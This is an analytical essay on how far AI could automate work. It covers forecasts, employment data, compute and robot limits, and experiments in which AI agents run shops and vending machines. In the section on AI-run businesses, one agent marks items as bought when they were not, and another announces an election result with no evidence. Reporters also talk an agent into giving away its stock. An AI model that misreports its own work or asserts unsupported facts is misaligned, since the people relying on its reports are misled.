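Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that involve interpreting images and asked 3,778 people who knew the tasks how accurate a system would have to be. In the model, firms acting separately found it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. The share was much higher when one supplier could serve the whole economy, and firms that adopted such a service typically automated most of the task.

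The authors conclude that partial automation will often be the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. They expect this to hold for language models too, since these also show diminishing returns. But a few companies train general-purpose models and sell them to millions of customers. That is much closer to the case in the last column of the table than to a factory paying for its own inspection system, so the 11% figure is a poor guide to office work. The argument applies better to costs that firms can't share, such as teaching a system one company's exceptions and unwritten rules.

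### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues' survey shows how much weight economists give to these obstacles. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, of whom about 3% completed a survey that took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only two of the economists came from the group invited for their prominence, which included Nobel laureates. The answers date from October 2025 to February 2026.

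Participants considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can help in any home or factory.

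On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public 18.1%. Respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match, so the question, like LEAP's, was partly about opinion.

| Economists' median forecast | 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
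|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the economists forecast growth for 2050 of 2% in the slow scenario and 2.8% in the moderate one. Karger and colleagues compared the slow and rapid scenarios and attributed a little over half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million people, to AI, and the rest to ageing and other trends. The economists also expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050 if progress is rapid, which is consistent with people moving into work that machines can't do or that customers want a person to do.

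These forecasts seem very mild for a world in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. Growth of 3.5% would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. AI could produce that gain by making a fifth of all work instant, even under the fixed-proportions formula, the most pessimistic version. Allowing for the smaller workforce, the share is about a quarter. But in the scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work two decades before 2050, at no greater cost. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that some economic models predict growth of 30% or more with fully autonomous AI. It adds that the researchers themselves suspect participants may have relied too heavily on the historical data that the survey displayed prominently.

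The economists' most common reason for caution was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they appeared. Other economists pointed to ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The scenarios also describe what AI can do but not how firms use it.

Delay is a good explanation for the 2030 forecast, because few firms could reorganise within months of such AI appearing. It is less convincing for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years. Growth of only 3.5% by then would require either that much of the economy's work remains hard to automate and little else can replace it, or that laws keep people in jobs machines could do. Both are possible, but they are strong assumptions about AI that could already run companies and work in factories by 2030.

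Many of the economists were unsure. For the rapid scenario in 2050, their typical 80% range was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. The AI experts' median growth forecast was 5.3%. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts.

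The 14% probability may also be out of date. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the survey closed, succeeded at about half of METR's twelve-hour software tasks. That is roughly the coding ability the slow scenario describes for 2030, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work.

### What has happened to jobs so far

If firms were already replacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should have risen most in the occupations where AI can do the most. In early 2026, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in these occupations since late 2022, although hiring of younger workers seemed to have slowed. By November, people at the 58 companies Anthropic's researchers visited for *Working with AI* were describing few layoffs but less hiring.

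The evidence on young workers is mixed. Tawil cites a Stanford study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Karger and colleagues' research review describes a Danish study that found a similar decline, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether young people's employers had adopted AI. This suggests that something else, such as weaker demand for software, caused at least part of the decline. Wages in the most exposed sectors have not fallen.

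A low number of layoffs is weak evidence that AI has replaced little work. A company that loses 15% of its staff every year and replaces none of them shrinks by 39% in three years without laying anyone off. Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI can overstate its effect, since an executive may blame AI rather than admit that sales are falling. Hiring is a better early sign, and it suggests a modest effect concentrated among people starting their careers.

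Employment can also hold up because cheaper work attracts more customers, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If AI halves the cost of a legal contract and people then buy three times as many, lawyers have more work than before. But Fortune (2026) notes that markets and workers need time to adjust, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

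### Anthropic as an early adopter

Many of the usual obstacles to automating work are absent at Anthropic, which makes the AI, does most of its work digitally, and has staff who are keen to use it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's hiring records, calendars and AI usage. By August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary.

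Code changes per engineer had risen 5.1-fold since December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters wrote much more code after they started. Colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. But engineers chose when to adopt, so some of the difference may reflect who they were or what they were working on. Chen and Stratton's results also give reason to doubt that five times as many code changes means five times as much finished software.

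*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for human input, which made people the bottleneck. By the bottleneck formula, even infinitely fast agents would complete a session only 1.25 times as quickly, while removing the waiting would make it five times as quick. These figures overstate what the company loses from the waiting, because one person can run several sessions at once and a waiting agent costs little.

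Reading is a large part of the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long a person would need to read a week's output from their agents at 250 words a minute:

- 12 hours in marketing and communications
- 26 hours in legal, policy and trust
- 43 hours in finance and accounting
- 424 hours in engineering and research

An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of it. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents and having some agents review the work of others. The share of their Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Meetings also take up 20% more of the typical employee's time than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown.

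AI has eased other bottlenecks by letting people do work they used to pass to specialists. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, describes a salesperson who spent three or four hours building a business dashboard with AI, a job that would previously have taken engineers several days. If people can change tasks this easily, it is more realistic to assume that they can move to whatever AI leaves undone, at least in office work.

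AI has not reduced total employment at Anthropic, which tripled in size in a year and added technical jobs, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But the share of junior employees fell, from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Managers now look more for judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein takes this to mean that they trust agents with well-defined tasks but not yet with a senior engineer's decisions. He adds that senior engineers start as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of senior engineers to supervise AI.

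Anthropic has an interest in showing that its agents transform companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing, when the company was expected to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's growth also makes it a poor guide to other companies. A company whose sales are tripling can use five times as much code and can find new work for people whose tasks AI has taken over. An insurer with a steady number of customers has no use for five times as many settled claims, so the same productivity gain would be much more likely to lead to layoffs.

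## The computing power, electricity and robots it would take

Firms that want AI to do most of their work also need enough chips, electricity and robots. By a rough estimate, the chips running in late 2026 could supply the computing for AI to do the work of 130 million full-time desk workers, while about a billion people do such work. Robots are much further from meeting the need.

### From chips to desk workers

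A simple formula converts computing power into labour:

AI worker-equivalents = computing power available for running models / computing power one agent uses while doing a worker's job

The formula covers only tasks that AI can already do. More chips would let an AI settle more insurance claims, but would not stop it from getting some kinds of claims wrong.

Computing power for AI is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the power of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Capacity has been growing by a factor of 2.6 to 3 a year, and at that rate the 16 million would become about 45 million by the end of 2026. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026)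 reports that some 60 large sites had 12 million H100e in July, or 27% of the world total. That implies a world total of 44 million, though the count includes sites still under construction.

AI companies also need chips to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025. The same share of the world's chips would be equivalent to 20 million H100s. This estimate is generous, because social media companies currently use many of those chips to choose advertisements and videos for their users.

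Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated the output of 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of world supply, if they all ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. With agents that read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, the chips would produce 6 billion tokens a second, or about 750 per H100e. Epoch AI's guesses about prices and profit margins imply that a leading model such as GPT-5.5 costs about four times as much to run, which would lower output to about 190 tokens a second per H100e.

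GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, with a midpoint of about 2.5 million on a logarithmic scale.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available for running models | 45 million × 44% | 20 million H100e |
| Daily output of each H100e | 190 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds | 16 million tokens |
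| Workers per H100e | 16 million / 2.5 million | 6.5 |
| Worker-equivalents | 20 million × 6.5 | 130 million |

Other estimates are similar. *Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, so a chip that runs all day does the work of six people. It also estimates that there are roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could run 7 million digital workers in 2025, or about 15 per H100e, but its 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

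The total changes in proportion to the available computing power, and in inverse proportion to what each agent uses.

| Computing power for running models | 0.015 H100e per worker | 0.15 H100e per worker | 1.5 H100e per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million H100e | 130 million workers | 13 million | 1.3 million |
| 20 million H100e | 1.3 billion | 130 million | 13 million |
| 200 million H100e | 13 billion | 1.3 billion | 130 million |

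Estimates of the computing power an agent needs could plausibly be ten times too high or too low. If an AI needed only 240,000 tokens for a day's work, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how much a person thinks in a working day, the chips could support more than a billion workers. But if agents had to keep 128,000 tokens in view instead of 25,000, the Blackwell chips' output would fall from 6 billion tokens a second to 500 million. Before writing each token, a model has to read back its stored record of everything in view. By Epoch AI's figures, that record takes about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,500 tokens, and would take about 4 gigabytes for 128,000. An agent that has to keep a long project in view therefore needs far more memory, and more calculation, than one that answers a single letter.

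The estimate also assumes that chips run day and night. If customers needed all the work done in the same eight hours, the total would fall to about 43 million.

Agents have also been using more computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. In one month, Meta's employees used roughly a million output tokens each per working day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 5 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. The employees at Meta and Apple were still doing much of their own work.

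### How far chip growth could go by 2030

At its current growth rate of 2.6 times a year, computing power increases tenfold in about two years and five months. *AI 2027*'s *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100e in the world by the end of 2027, and the current trend would give about 117 million.

The trend may not last much longer. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI argues that the leading companies' current growth cannot continue for long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If spending stopped growing after 2027, the world would still add about 72 million H100e that year. If chips then gave 30% more computing power per dollar each year, as they have in the past, the same spending would add 94 million in 2028, 122 million in 2029 and 158 million in 2030.

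| Path to the end of 2030 | Chips in the world | Worker-equivalents at today's use per agent | If each agent uses ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2.6 times a year | 2.1 billion H100e | 5.9 billion | 590 million |
| Spending stays flat after 2027 | 490 million H100e | 1.4 billion | 140 million |

Even if spending stays flat, the chips of 2030 could run an AI agent for every desk worker in the world, provided each agent needs no more computing than today's. If better agents need ten times as much, the chips could run one for only about one in seven desk workers. The amount of computing a competent agent needs therefore matters more than whether the building boom continues at full speed.

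Software improvements could let the same chips run more agents. *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. But demand has grown faster. The number of tokens that companies process has been rising about tenfold a year, and the price of renting chips rose by around 30% in early 2026. A shortage would not stop automation, but it would lead suppliers to sell their computing power to whoever pays most. Programming and legal work would get it before routine correspondence, so the shortage would reduce AI's share of work measured by value less than its share measured by number of tasks.

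### Electricity

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. This includes cooling, networking and other equipment, which use more power than the chips. Each H100e therefore needs about 1.5 kilowatts, and each worker-equivalent about 230 watts day and night. That is 5.5 kilowatt-hours a day, about a fifth of what an average American household uses.

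| Desk workers replaced | Power for the agents | Power if training and research keep their current share |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 30 GW | 68 GW |
| 500 million | 115 GW | 260 GW |
| 1 billion | 230 GW | 520 GW |

According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), data centres of all kinds use around 1.5% of the world's electricity. That is about 50 GW on average. With today's chips, a billion AI desk workers would need more than four times that, or ten times if training grew in proportion.

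Newer chips would need less electricity for the same work. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity tripled, so each watt did about a third more computing each year. Four more years at that rate would cut the figure for a billion workers from 230 GW to about 73 GW, or 165 GW with training and research. Those totals are within the range that forecasters already discuss. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI data centres in the United States alone could reach 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

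*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports a more cautious forecast from the International Energy Agency, in which demand doubles by the end of the decade. It lists 93 large sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Twice the power and 3.2 times the computing per watt would give about six times today's computing power, enough for roughly 800 million desk workers if each agent needs as much computing as it does today. The real figure would probably be lower, because the average chip improves more slowly when companies install fewer new ones.

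Connecting a data centre to the grid is harder than generating the power. Companies have avoided the wait for a connection by burning natural gas on site, and xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. Data centres could also use less power when other demand peaks. According to Ostrovsky, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25% in this way could free 76 GW of existing grid capacity in the United States, though operators would first have to solve difficult technical problems. Local opposition may be harder to overcome. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area.

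### GATE, a model of the whole process

The estimates above treat spending on chips as given. In reality it depends on how much money AI makes. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that includes this feedback. It works in three steps:

1. **Investment becomes effective compute.** Society spends money on chips, factories, data centres and research. Effective compute is the resulting computing power, adjusted for better algorithms.
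2. **Effective compute automates tasks.** Computing power for training determines which tasks AI can do. Computing power for running models determines how many digital workers are available for each of them.
3. **Automation raises output.** AI, people and capital together produce goods and services. Society consumes part of the output and invests the rest, some of it in more AI, which starts the cycle again.

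The model's main result is that economic growth can accelerate through this cycle, because training better AI extends it to new tasks and the extra output pays for the next round of training. Epoch AI's spending figures imply that if the whole industry had to keep quadrupling its computing power every year, its spending would have to more than double annually. Starting from 1% of world output in 2027, four doublings would take spending to 16% of today's output by 2031. The world currently invests about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses and roads. Investors could sustain that growth in spending only if AI had already made the economy much larger.

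*GATE* also includes forces that slow growth. Building too fast raises costs, energy can run short, and tasks that people still do can hold back the rest. Users can make land or natural resources a fixed limit. They can also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force. Neither extreme is realistic, but comparing them shows how much the results depend on retraining.

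One reason for caution is that the model calculates the best plan for an imaginary planner who wants to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The resulting investment is what would be worthwhile under the model's assumptions, which can be far more than banks and shareholders would risk. Users can add uncertainty about AI, or benefits of research that investors do not capture, and both tend to reduce the calculated investment.

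*GATE* acknowledges other simplifications in its model. Progress depends on effective compute, with no separate role for the amount or quality of training data. The list of tasks is fixed, so people cannot move into new kinds of work as former farm workers did. The model also does not distinguish manual tasks from mental ones. This is a serious omission for a forecast of "most work", because the model allows enough computing power to automate a plumber's job even if nobody has built a robot that can do it. Its growth paths are therefore more useful for studying how investment and automation affect each other than for predicting when the whole economy will be automated.

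### Robots

Robots can now do some factory work reliably. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 500 parts in an eight-hour shift would fail on 20. At two minutes per fix, a worker would spend 40 minutes on each robot and could look after 12. That could be useful to a factory, but it is one job in a place where the parts and movements are predictable.

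Artificial Analysis tested a wider range of tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). General-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is impressive for a model that is not a specialised robot controller. However, failures outside a simulation can do serious harm, such as when a robot drops a patient or a pan of hot oil.

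Even perfect robot software would need bodies to run on. The number of robots needed follows from a few rough assumptions:

- The world has about 3.5 billion workers. Without the billion desk workers, 2.5 billion do mainly physical work, including farming, cleaning and care.
- "Most" means half of that work, or the work of 1.25 billion people.
- A robot works as fast as a person, but for 120 hours a week instead of 40, so it replaces three people.

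These assumptions give about 420 million robots. Factories have been installing roughly half a million industrial robots a year, but most of those are fixed arms that repeat one movement. For robots that can move around and change tasks, the table assumes that manufacturers make 100,000 in 2027 and that none wear out.

| Yearly growth in output | Robots by the end of 2030 | Robots by the end of 2040 | Output in 2040 |
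|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 million | 58 million | 19 million |
| 75% | 1.1 million | 340 million | 144 million |
| 100% | 1.5 million | 1.6 billion | 819 million |

The conclusion for 2030 hardly depends on the assumptions. Even if robot output doubled every year, the robots could replace only 4.5 million people, or 0.2% of physical workers. Starting with a million robots in 2027 instead of 100,000 would raise that share to 2%.

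With growth of 50% a year, robots would do about 7% of physical work by 2040. With growth of 75%, they would do about 40%, but manufacturers would have to make more robots that year than the roughly 90 million vehicles the car industry now makes annually. Such growth for 13 years would be extraordinary for a machine with motors, gears and batteries. It might be possible if robots did much of the work of building robots, but they would first have to become good enough at it.

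### Which input runs short first

The first limit on AI doing desk work in 2030 is likely to be the supply of memory and the specialised packaging that joins it to AI chips. The four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They can't get much more by outbidding other buyers, so their supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand production. Long-running agents tighten the limit because they need so much memory.

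The shortage has already spread to ordinary computer memory. One common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to the blogger Alderson, who expects large new factories to start production in 2028. The investor Tunguz quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as saying in February 2026 that there would be no relief until 2028. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as greater than supply.

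Memory seems to be a tighter limit than power for now. Companies have ways to work around the grid, but no similar stopgap if they can't buy memory. Electricity also costs little compared with the chips it runs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company that starts building in 2028 could still finish by 2030. There is still a good case that power is the first limit. Morales calls grids the real bottleneck, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in October 2025 that chips might sit in storage because the company had no finished buildings to plug them into. Grid connections will probably become the tighter limit once the new memory factories open.

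For AI to do most economically valuable work by 2030, almost all of what it does would have to be desk work, because robots will be able to do so little of the world's physical work by then. Jobs that people can do entirely from home account for less than half of US wages, so AI would have to do nearly all the work in those jobs and parts of other jobs too.

Robots are likely to be the scarcest input in 2040. Fourteen years is long enough to build several generations of chip factories and power stations, and even flat spending would by then have produced far more computing power than desk work would need if each agent used as much as it does today. Computing power would still be the main limit if a competent agent needed a hundred times more than estimated here, for example because it had to keep track of months of a company's business.

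## Whether AI can make a company's major decisions

Running one company takes few chips, so a shortage of computing power would not prevent AI from serving as chief executive, though the quality of its decisions might. AI agents now run vending machines without losing money in most weeks, but a shop and a café managed by AI have yet to make a profit. In large companies, AI mostly advises the people who decide.

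### Kinds of decision and degrees of authority

Corporate decisions differ in how much money they commit and how long it takes to learn whether they were right. Six kinds cover most of them:

- **Routine operations:** ordering supplies, scheduling staff, answering complaints.
- **Pricing and purchasing:** what to charge, what to buy and from whom.
- **Hiring:** whom to employ, and whom to dismiss.
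- **Allocation of capital:** how to divide the firm's money among projects, such as a warehouse and a new product.
- **Mergers:** whether to buy, sell or combine with another company.
- **Strategy:** which markets to compete in, and which to leave.

For each kind, AI can advise a person who decides, make decisions that a person must approve, or decide and act by itself. The table sorts real examples by kind and by the AI's role.

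| Decision | AI advises | AI decides, a person approves | AI decides and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine operations | Summarises papers for boards | Agents write code that engineers review | Orders bread for a Stockholm café |
| Pricing and purchasing | | Chooses stock for an office shop | Sets prices and buys stock for a San Francisco shop |
| Hiring | | Recommends dismissing a shop worker | Interviews baristas and makes job offers |
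| Allocation of capital | | | Spends a $100,000 budget to open the shop |
| Mergers | Argues against each deal a company considers | | |
| Strategy | Plays an activist investor for a chief executive | | Decides what kind of shop to open |

AI has the most authority where the least money is at stake. Every example in the last column comes from an experiment with a small business, while the examples for mergers and large-company strategy are all in the first column.

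An AI system's job title shows little about where it belongs in the grid. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the Chinese games company NetDragon appointed Tang Yu, an AI-powered virtual executive, as a rotating chief executive. The rum producer Dictador gave the title to a humanoid robot, Mika, in 2022, but its human executives kept the major decisions, and Mika's duties included helping to choose artists to design bottles. To judge whether such a system runs anything, one would need to know which payments, contracts and dismissals it can order without a person's signature, and how often people overrule it.

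### How boards use AI now

Boards mostly use AI to prepare for meetings, often without a formal policy. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, as saying that AI mainly summarises papers and tidies minutes. In April, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100 index of the largest London-listed firms to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse issues in advance.

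Some companies use AI to raise objections. One chief executive has it play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes frequent acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal. This is a sensible use of a system that makes mistakes, because a good objection could keep the board from overpaying and a bad one wastes only a few minutes.

Some boards have reportedly also used AI to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. If directors split five to five on a purchase and all agree to follow the AI's recommendation, the AI has made the decision, even though its role was formally only to advise.

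Few boards have given AI a vote. Mark Freebairn of the recruitment firm Odgers knows of some, but calls the practice "very uncommon". Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI board member named SKAI in 2025, and the fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

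One vote rarely changes a board's decision. If six other directors each have a 90% chance of supporting a proposal and decide independently, they split three to three only about 1.5% of the time. An AI that writes the summaries all the directors read could have more influence than one that votes.

Board Intelligence, which makes AI software for boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep as AI improves. That measures only how many boards are discussing the question, and the company's customers may be keener on AI than most. Even its chief executive, Pippa Begg, told Birchall that a formal vote for AI would be "a dangerous leap".

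### Project Vend

The best evidence on AI that decides and acts comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, started with some money and instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers and change prices. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, unknown to Claudius, also acted as its wholesalers.

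Claudius lost money, largely because it was too accommodating to customers. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

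A second phase used newer models and better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, track its orders and take payment before buying. The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), found that by December the business rarely had a losing week and had expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. However, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, so the shop still gave money away in other ways. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash's management.

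Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A company that puts AI managers in charge of AI workers could easily repeat this mistake, because a supervisor catches few errors that it would have made itself. It helped more when Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its offers less generous and more realistic.

Some of the remaining errors could have led to legal trouble. Until an employee intervened, Cash and Claudius were ready to set a price for onions months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, though it had no evidence of the vote. Claudius still could not make payments itself, so its purchases had to go through a person.

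Customers with a motive to cheat did much more damage. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing the machine talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A shop and a café

By the summer of 2025, AI agents were making all the business decisions for seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a payment card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

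*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit. The fired worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

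In the grid, this counts as a decision subject to approval, but even that overstates Luna's role, because people chose when to raise the question. Noticing when a decision is needed is a large part of a manager's job. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona was good at setting up the business. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at daily operations. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, so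 the baristas had to stop selling sandwiches.

Andon Labs blames the limited context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona loses track of it. Better notes could fix this, and a company's stock system would normally keep such records. Luna's forgotten policy suggests that notes help only if the agent checks them.

In its first few weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on one-time set-up costs. But it was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and many days when running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. If each customer spent $8, ten customers would bring in $80, less than one barista's wages for the day, so a cheaper model would not have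 made the café profitable.

Many new shops and cafés lose money under human owners too. Without a human manager given the same premises and budget for comparison, nobody can tell how much of these losses came from having an AI in charge. The forgotten policy and the gloves are clearer evidence of the AI's shortcomings, because a competent manager would rarely make such mistakes.

Agents also struggle when many things happen at once, as is normal in a large firm. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how Vendo lost track of several orders, marked items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before. Vendo did reject a forged letter that named senior staff. It also refused to shut down and hand control to a human, which was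 reasonable because the request came from someone testing it as a customer, and a shop manager should not resign because a customer asks.

Petersson nevertheless said in June that he doubted people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine. He guessed that AI was two years from being able to run a company like Walmart and five years from being able to run health care. Two years is very little time to go from running a shop that has never made a profit to running the world's largest retailer, and the experiments provide no measurements from which to estimate how long that would take.

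### A simulated year in business

A simulation can repeat the same year many times, whereas a real shop takes months to produce one result. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model must find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and move stock from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

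The table gives average balances from September 2026, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column compares them with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, a figure that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites. The percentages are only a rough guide because the $63,000 is an estimate, not a human player's score.

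| Model | Final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate it would reach $63,000 in mid-2031. Growth could speed up, but $63,000 would still only be a good result for running one vending machine, whose owner never has to decide whether to enter a new market or close a division.

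Skill at other work does not reliably carry over to running a company. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best when Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, but Fable 5.1 earned only about a third as much as Astra here. A company that chose an AI manager by its general test scores could therefore end up with a poor one.

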